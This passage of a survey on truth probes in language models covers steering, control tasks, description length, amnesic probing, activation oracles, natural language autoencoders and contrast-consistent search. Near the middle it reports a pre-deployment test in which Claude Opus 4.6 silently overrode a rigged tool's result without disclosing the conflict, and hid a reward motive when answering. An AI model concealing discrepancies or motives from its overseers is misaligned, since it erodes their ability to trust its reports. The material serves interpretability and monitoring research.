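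Without steering, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. With the strength tuned separately for each direction, steering along random directions gave 31.2%, along the probe weights 34.8%, and along the mean difference 42.3%. So the mean difference also worked best with tuned strengths, in a different model and at a different site. It also disturbed the model more, raising the error in predicting ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, while the probe weights raised it to 2.21. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the mean difference raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions helped a little on other question sets. For example, they raised multiple-choice accuracy on Natural Questions, which collects real Google queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%.

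### Why the mean difference is a safe direction to push

EleutherAI, a research group, published a proof that accounts for part of this pattern. Suppose that later layers read truth, or something correlated with it, through an unknown weighted sum $\beta \cdot h$, and that this readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess would. Then $\beta$ must have a positive dot product with the mean difference. Otherwise, the average score of true statements would be no higher than that of false ones, and for the usual loss functions such a readout can't beat a constant guess. Nothing else about $\beta$ is fixed, so if a push has a component at right angles to the mean difference, some readouts could give that component a large opposite weight, and the push would move their scores the wrong way. Only a push along the mean difference is certain to move the score of every such readout the right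 way.

In the two-dimensional example, a readout with $\beta = (1, 2)$ is poor, but it scores true statements higher on average. Moving an activation one unit along $(1, 0)$ raises its score under this readout by 1, while moving it one unit along the better classifier's direction, $(0.81, -0.59)$, lowers the score by about 0.36.

The proof covers the worst case, but a real model has one particular set of later layers. If those layers cancel the nuisance as the best classifier does, pushing along the classifier's direction changes their score more per unit of length than pushing along the mean difference. The near-tie in LLaMA-2-70B would be consistent with later layers that work somewhat like this, though nobody has shown that they do. The theorem also does not explain why mean differences often transfer well as classifiers, which EleutherAI lists as an open question.

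### Centroids in place of activations

All of these probes start from activations, which show where an input lies in the model's internal space and only indirectly what the model goes on to do with it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, propose probing a different vector. For a component $f$ of the network, such as one MLP, the centroid at input $x$ is

$$c(x) = J_f(x)^\top \mathbf{1}$$

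where $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In other words, the centroid gives the rate at which the sum of the component's outputs changes with each of its inputs.

Suppose a component has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outputs $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ both outputs are active and their sum is $2x_1$, so the centroid is $(2, 0)$. At $(5, 0)$ the activation is different, but both outputs are still active, so the centroid is the same. At $(1, 3)$ the second output is zero and the sum is $x_1 + x_2$, so the centroid is $(1, 1)$. Inputs share a centroid when the component applies the same formula to them, and Walker and colleagues argue that this should filter out features that are present but unused. In a test with coloured pictures of clothing, a linear probe could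 read the colour from an image classifier's activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task, but its success on centroids depended on how relevant colour was.

The truth experiment compared a probe trained on activations with one trained on centroids, using the datasets and mass-mean probes of Marks and Tegmark. The activations and centroids both came from the MLP in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Both probes were trained on the *likely* dataset and tested on the true/false datasets. The centroid probe transferred better, but extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for the activations.

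Walker and colleagues take this as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement, but the centroid probe may simply be better at detecting plausibility. Both probes learned to tell probable from improbable text, and in several of the test sets the true statements tend to be the more probable ones. Testing whether centroids are better than activations for reading truth would require training both probes on true and false statements, then comparing them on datasets where the true statements are not the more plausible ones.

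## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe

A truth probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from its labels instead of what the language model computed. Researchers debated this in 2019 and 2020, mostly for grammar probes. The usual test case was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe could score well by identifying each word from its activation and assigning the tag that word usually had in the training data, even if the activation contained no information about grammar.

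### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a second task that requires only memorization. They randomly assigned each distinct word in the data one of the 45 real part-of-speech tags, matching how often each real tag occurs. The word kept that tag in every sentence, so if "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb throughout the training and test data. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags. No language model could have learned the arbitrary tags in advance, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

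Hewitt and Liang took activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. They compared linear probes with small neural networks of one or two hidden layers, first at a common default size and then with a bottleneck of 10 dimensions. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Size | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
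|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The six probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags but differ by up to 29 points on the random tags, so the neural probes' 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorization. The linear probe also memorized a lot, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorization. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help. In another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

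Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would let a probe there gain accuracy by memorizing.

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, so its training accuracy means little. Testing it on held-out sentences reveals memorization unless the memorized items recur there with the same labels. In Marks and Tegmark's city data, each city appears in one true sentence and one false one. A probe that had memorized "Denver" as true in training would get the held-out Denver sentence wrong. Memorizing cities therefore can't explain those probes' accuracy, although plausible wording still might.

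Other data need a control designed for them. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, activations copied from early in a step-by-step solution produce correct answers more often than those copied from later in it, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. They therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. At the layers they focus on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

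### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it". They start from the common description of probing as a way to find out how much information an activation holds about a label. Information theory has an exact measure for this, mutual information:

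$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the label, $R$ is the activation, $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to state the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed once $R$ is known. If true and false statements are equally common, $H(T)$ is 1 bit.

A probe's average loss on new data, in bits, is an upper bound on $H(T \mid R)$, which nobody can compute directly. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on balanced labels therefore shows that the activation holds at least 0.8 bits about the label. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so anyone who wants to measure information should use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex, and the advice to keep probes simple is wrong.

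The data-processing inequality undermines this measurement, because a computation cannot add information about a label to its input. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so they don't hold less either. Under that condition, the activations of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

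The same reasoning applies to truth. Anyone who knows geography can label "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" as false from the sentence alone. If an untrained network's activations differed for every sentence, they would also contain enough information to determine the label. A large enough probe could reconstruct the sentence from them and judge it using knowledge acquired in its own training. By the mutual-information standard this would be a good probe, but it would reveal nothing about whether the language model distinguishes true statements from false ones.

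The argument is sound, but it counts against mutual information as the goal more than against simple probes. Most researchers want to know how easily a property can be extracted, as in Alain and Bengio's comparison of a photograph with a dump of its file. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. They also propose a more informative baseline, in which a probe is given only the word's identity, without its context. BERT beat this baseline on part of speech in only five of eleven languages, so part-of-speech tagging was evidently a poor test of whether a model represents sentence structure. On grammatical dependencies, BERT beat the baseline in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%.

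Control tasks have a related weakness, because the activation can also help the probe learn random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe is a language model, and it scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations don't help with random labels. An activation that preserves word identity makes those labels easy to learn, so a high control score can reflect the activation as well as the probe.

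### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same probe, and it gave the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label would take $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.07 bits when $p$ is 0.95 and 3.3 bits when $p$ is 0.1.

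Bob does not start with the probe, so its cost has to count as well. In online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far, then use it to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \big(-\log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)\big)$$

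where $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the activation and label of example $j$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose Alice has 16 statements labelled true or false and sends the labels in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The first block takes 4 bits because there is no probe yet. If a probe trained on those four labels gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, that block takes 1.3 bits. If the retrained probe gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 0.95, that block takes 0.6 bits. The total is 5.9 bits, compared with 16 bits without a probe.

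If the activations come from another layer, where the pattern is harder to find, the probe trained on four examples might still give each label a probability of 0.5, so the second block takes 4 bits. The probe trained on eight examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.7, so the third block takes 4.1 bits and the total is 12.1. With enough further data, probes on the two layers might reach the same accuracy, but the second layer would still have the longer code because its probe needed more examples to get there.

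Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using the two-hidden-layer probe that had looked unselective. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random tags took 515. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. An alternative method that counts the probe's weights directly in the code length gave similar results. Code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the probe's size.

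A short code shows that the labels are easy to learn from the activations, but not which property makes them easy to learn. In the Spanish translations, for example, truth and plausibility nearly coincide, so activations that represented only plausibility would also give a short code. Description length and control tasks therefore cannot replace a test on data where truth and plausibility differ.

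### Removing what the probe found

The model may also not use information that is easy to extract. The steering experiments on LLaMA-2 tested this by adding a truth direction and checking whether the output changed. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed a property from BERT's final activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words.

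They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the activations onto the space at right angles to its weights, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, which is high because it could see the word it had to output. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

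| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

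Probes could read phrase boundaries quite accurately, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. When the word was hidden from BERT, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points from a baseline of about 58%. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy BERT lost after removal, though six properties are too few to establish much about probing in general.

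The dependency result is weaker than it looks, because removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroys word prediction almost as thoroughly as removing the chosen ones. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer found that repeated projection makes random changes to the activations as well as the intended one, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove information more precisely.

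The two-dimensional example with truth along $(1, 0)$ and an overlapping nuisance feature shows where the extra damage comes from. The best classifier points along $(0.81, -0.59)$. Projecting out that direction leaves a difference between the class averages along the remaining one, and a new probe classifies about 61% of statements correctly. A second projection would remove that direction too, along with any other information in it. Mean projection, a newer method, instead removes the difference between the class averages, $(1, 0)$. This single step removes all linear information about truth and leaves the second coordinate intact. So for removal, as for steering, the mean difference is a better choice than the weights of the best classifier.

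### Readouts that answer in words

The largest readouts now in use are language models trained to describe the contents of another model's activations in words. LatentQA, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2024, trains a decoder on questions about activations, paired with answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues combined this kind of training with yes-or-no classification tasks and prediction of the text before or after the activations. The oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It receives activations in place of some of its prompt tokens, followed by a question in plain English. Training used about a million examples and, for an 8-billion-parameter model, took 10 hours of computing time on an H100 chip.

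Activation oracles are an extreme case in the dispute over probe complexity. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a "text-inversion" problem, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from the text alone. If an oracle were asked whether a statement about Denver is true, it could reconstruct the statement and answer from its own knowledge of geography. Its answer would be correct even if the model under study had never represented the statement as true or false.

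An oracle's failure to answer is ambiguous too, because a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle being able to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Answers can also be too generic to check, as about half of the free-text answers were in an evaluation of oracles for Qwen3 models on safety tasks, cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

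### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training to properties that researchers can already label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid such labels by training two models together at Anthropic. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text $z$, and a reconstructor has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimizes

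$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. This is the same reconstruction idea as in a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English as the code.

Both start as copies of the model under study. Without further training, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first train the pair on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average activation would score 0%. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80% by rewarding the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

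A text can be false and still allow good reconstruction. It could also work as a private code between the two models. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. False statements were a bigger problem, because the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 invented details about the input at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce the rate.

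To study these invented claims, they ran the verbalizer on ordinary text and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim against the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific names or quotations. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true. These results are all for claims about the input, which anyone can check, and it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

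Interventions provide some evidence on that point. In one test, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text for a single token, converted both versions back to activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model uses to choose between odd and even. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

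The method is harder to assess on questions of honesty. In a pre-deployment test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite an instruction to report results accurately. The verbalizer's text referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. An independent method that traces how internal features affect the output confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. This explains where the number came from, but it doesn't show whether "deception" is the right word for what the model represented.

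Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the text these produce to form hypotheses, then checking those with other methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes a shift away from fully explaining neural networks and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

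## Searching for truth without labels

Truth probes normally learn from labels that people supply, so they are limited to questions people can answer, and they learn any mistakes in the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If a model represents truth along a direction, searching for directions that respect this rule might find it. Marks and Tegmark compared this method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), with labelled probes on LLaMA-2.

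### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and doesn't require their answers. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text, $x^+$, that ends in "Yes" and another, $x^-$, that ends in "No". Exactly one is correct. The researcher runs both through the model and stores the activation at the last token of each.

These activations differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that output 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No" would satisfy the rule but answer "Yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the two sets separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

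They then train a linear probe that turns each normalized activation into a probability that the text is true. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ as the two probabilities for a question, the loss is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all questions. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one of them is close to 0.

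| Case | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Degenerate pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both texts rated false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Good pair, reversed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for everything. To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and says "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. For the good pair, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

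The reversed pair has the same loss as the good one, so the loss does not show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options on the test set and kept the better one, which uses the labels to make one binary choice. They also propose a way to choose without labels, by taking two statements that land on opposite sides and joining them with "and". One of the two is true and the other is false, so the joined statement is false, and the side it lands on is the false side, provided that the model handles "and" correctly.

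### Accuracy compared with the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of short texts, reading comprehension and common sense. For reviews, the two texts in a pair end in "positive" and "negative" instead of "Yes" and "No". The scoring labels mark whether the supplied answer is correct, which is close to marking whether a statement is true.

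The baseline is zero-shot answering, which takes whichever answer the model rates as more probable. Shifting the cutoff until half the predictions fell on each answer improved it. The averages exclude the model T0 because its training included nine of the ten datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent for the other five models.

| Model | Zero-shot, calibrated | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
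|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average gain is 4 points, and T5 alone accounts for more than 60% of it. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. It was 12.5 points less accurate than a probe trained with labels on the same activations, so it left much of the readable information about the answers unused.

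CCS would be most valuable when a model's outputs are false but its activations contain the right answer. To simulate this, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating falsehoods. The absurd answers barely affected most of the other models. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying.

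A test on DeBERTa is better evidence that CCS can find more than can be read from the model's outputs. The test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. Its prompts had "positive" or "negative" in the middle, so the output at the last token should be uninformative. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a readout of the model's outputs.

### Many features satisfy the same loss

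Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however arbitrary, some probe has zero loss and gives $h$ as its answers.

The proof constructs a probe that outputs $h(q)$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q)$ for the "No" text. The two outputs always sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ is $h(q)$.

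Suppose the questions are about film reviews, and a researcher randomly adds "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of both texts in each pair. One probe tracks whether the label fits the review, and another tracks the added word.

| Review | Added word | Truth probe: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Word probe: $p^+$, $p^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
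| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every row. A probe that detected only the word "Shed" would have nonzero loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same output. The word probe has to respond to the combination of the added word and the label "positive" or "negative". Truth in this task also depends on a combination: the label and the review's sentiment. Normalizing removes the average effect of the label but leaves both combinations in place.

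A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Farquhar and colleagues first change the confidence loss so that outputs near 1 count as confident, as outputs near 0 already do. Replacing each probability p in a pair with 1 − p then reverses the answer without changing the loss. Reversing the answers to selected questions can therefore turn any probe into one with any chosen pattern of answers and the same loss.

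These theorems show only that such probes exist. The probes need not be linear, and training might never find them. In practice, the probe CCS finds depends on the activations and the training procedure, so the case against CCS also requires experiments.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran the banana-and-shed test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, training each probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, on the differences between paired activations. All three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%) when the words were included. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its starting points. Logistic regression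 with labels still worked, so sentiment was still linearly readable.

Farquhar and colleagues used a more realistic distractor by inserting the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then adds "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the label, rather than representing anyone's opinion.

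A third experiment avoids that ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the test question. Chinchilla had to classify the topic of a text, and worked examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed at the task. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

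The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the prompt had to state Alice's opinion about five times before the probes clearly followed that opinion. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, the model's probes stayed accurate. On topic classification in Chinchilla, PCA and k-means found the correct answer despite the added words because the answer was the more prominent feature. The experiments suggest that these methods find whichever feature causes the most variation between paired activations. That feature is often truth, but a researcher without labels cannot confirm that it is.

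*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traced this preference to the confidence loss. In Llama-2-7B, full CCS was 87% accurate on film reviews, compared with 81% when trained with only the confidence loss and 60% with only the consistency loss. Ruling out the one-half solution by other means did not help, so the confidence loss must do more than rule it out. To push probabilities towards 0 or 1, the probe needs a direction along which activations lie far from the centre, which favours directions with high variance. Burns and colleagues' own results fit this account. The top principal component of the differences, which ignores the consistency rule, was 70.1% accurate, against 71.2% for CCS.

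### Listing the candidates

Farquhar and colleagues credit Burns with the reply that other features also satisfy the loss, but only a few, so researchers can list the candidates and work out which one is truth. Neither the theorems nor the experiments refute this. The theorems allow any probe, while a linear probe on real activations is limited to what the model represents linearly. In the experiments, the researchers planted the distractors and made them prominent.

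Schouten and Bloem provide a way to make the list. They score each unit-length direction $v$ by

$$S(v) = -\sum_i (v\cdot x_i^+)(v\cdot x_i^-)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ now stand for the normalized activations. A direction scores highly if the two members of each pair lie far out on opposite sides. The best directions are the eigenvectors of a matrix, which a computer can find exactly, so there is no dependence on a random start. Each comes with an eigenvalue that shows how well it separates the pairs. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in just one way.

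In COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem read the examples at its extremes and found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. Listing the candidates recovered a usable truth direction, but identifying it as truth required labels. Choosing among ten directions takes far fewer labels than fitting thousands of weights.

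The reply is weakest when the candidate features agree on every question that people can check. A model might have one feature for its own best estimate and another for what a well-informed expert would answer, and a few easy labelled questions would not tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting internet text requires tracking the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They have not shown that CCS picks up these features when nothing in the prompt points to them.

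Another response is to remove distractors before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes within each one. In a cluster where every text ends in "Shed", the word probe outputs 1 for every "positive" and 0 for every "negative", and normalizing removes this uniform difference. Truth remains because the reviews in the cluster still differ in sentiment. But if the clusters divided the reviews by sentiment, normalizing would remove truth.

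The problem also affects newer methods for getting answers without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the desired concept was not prominent at all. The "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, and the paper's method did no better than guessing. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three difficulties, including prominent features other than truth. No technique they tested handled the three reliably. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), includes tests on maths problems with distracting features added to the prompts.

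### The main direction of true–false differences

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, drops the consistency loss and the training altogether. The study uses minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the activation for the true sentence minus the activation for the false one, both taken at the full stop. The axis is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes

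$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

which is the top singular vector of the matrix with the $d_i$ as rows. Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and squaring removes the sign. The calculation therefore gives the same axis even if someone scrambles which sentence in each pair is true.

The mean difference lacks this property. If two pairs have differences $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, their mean is $(2, 0)$. If someone mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes $(-2, 1)$ and the mean becomes $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the original mean. The singular vector is $(1, 0)$ in both cases.

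Vicidomini tested the axis on 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters, using 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with true and false completions. On held-out pairs, the axis had an AUROC between 0.616 and 0.876, averaging 0.75. A logistic probe trained with labels did better in every model, averaging 0.83. The gap was 0.007 in an instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.150 in one Granite model.

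The axis did much better on familiar facts. On 45 pairs about capitals, chemical symbols and other common knowledge, it scored 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for the labelled probe. On CounterFact, where this model correctly completed only 32% of the prompts in a separate test, the axis scored 0.792 and the labelled probe 0.854. Picking the best of many layers raises any such score, so Vicidomini repeated the procedure on the familiar facts with true and false swapped at random within pairs. The average score fell to 0.588, and none of the 200 repetitions reached 0.938.

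### What the pairs supply in place of labels

Vicidomini's method finds the axis without labels showing which sentence in each pair is true, but whoever writes the pairs has to know the facts, because one sentence must be true and the other false. CCS doesn't require this knowledge, because "Yes" and "No" are opposite answers to a question whether or not anyone knows which is right. It can therefore be trained on questions that nobody can answer. Vicidomini's method also uses labels to decide which end of the axis is true and to choose the layer.

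The pairs also determine what else can influence the axis. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two sentences share, such as their topic and template, and leaves every difference between them. Ending both sentences with a full stop removes one of these differences by making the last token the same. When Vicidomini left it out, the last token was the word that differed, and the axis scored slightly above chance, at 0.534 on average, on the input embeddings, before the model had done any processing. With the full stop, that score is exactly 0.5.

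Pairing does not separate truth from plausibility, since the true completion in CounterFact will often also be the more probable one. Truth also may not be the largest remaining difference. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop in Llama-2-7B, the top principal component of the differences was 51% accurate on statements about cities, while the second was 97% accurate. When Vicidomini mixed ordinary statements with negated ones, the top direction aligned with negation instead of truth.

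## Why probes fail on negated and multi-step statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that an early truth classifier trained on sentences without "not" usually did worse than chance on sentences with it. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else, so a probe that reads truth should be able to classify both versions correctly.

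The classifier came from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They expected models to represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well describe this as an old misconception. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and companies. For each topic, they trained a classifier on activations from the other five and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. The classifier had three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe.

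### Worse than chance on "not"

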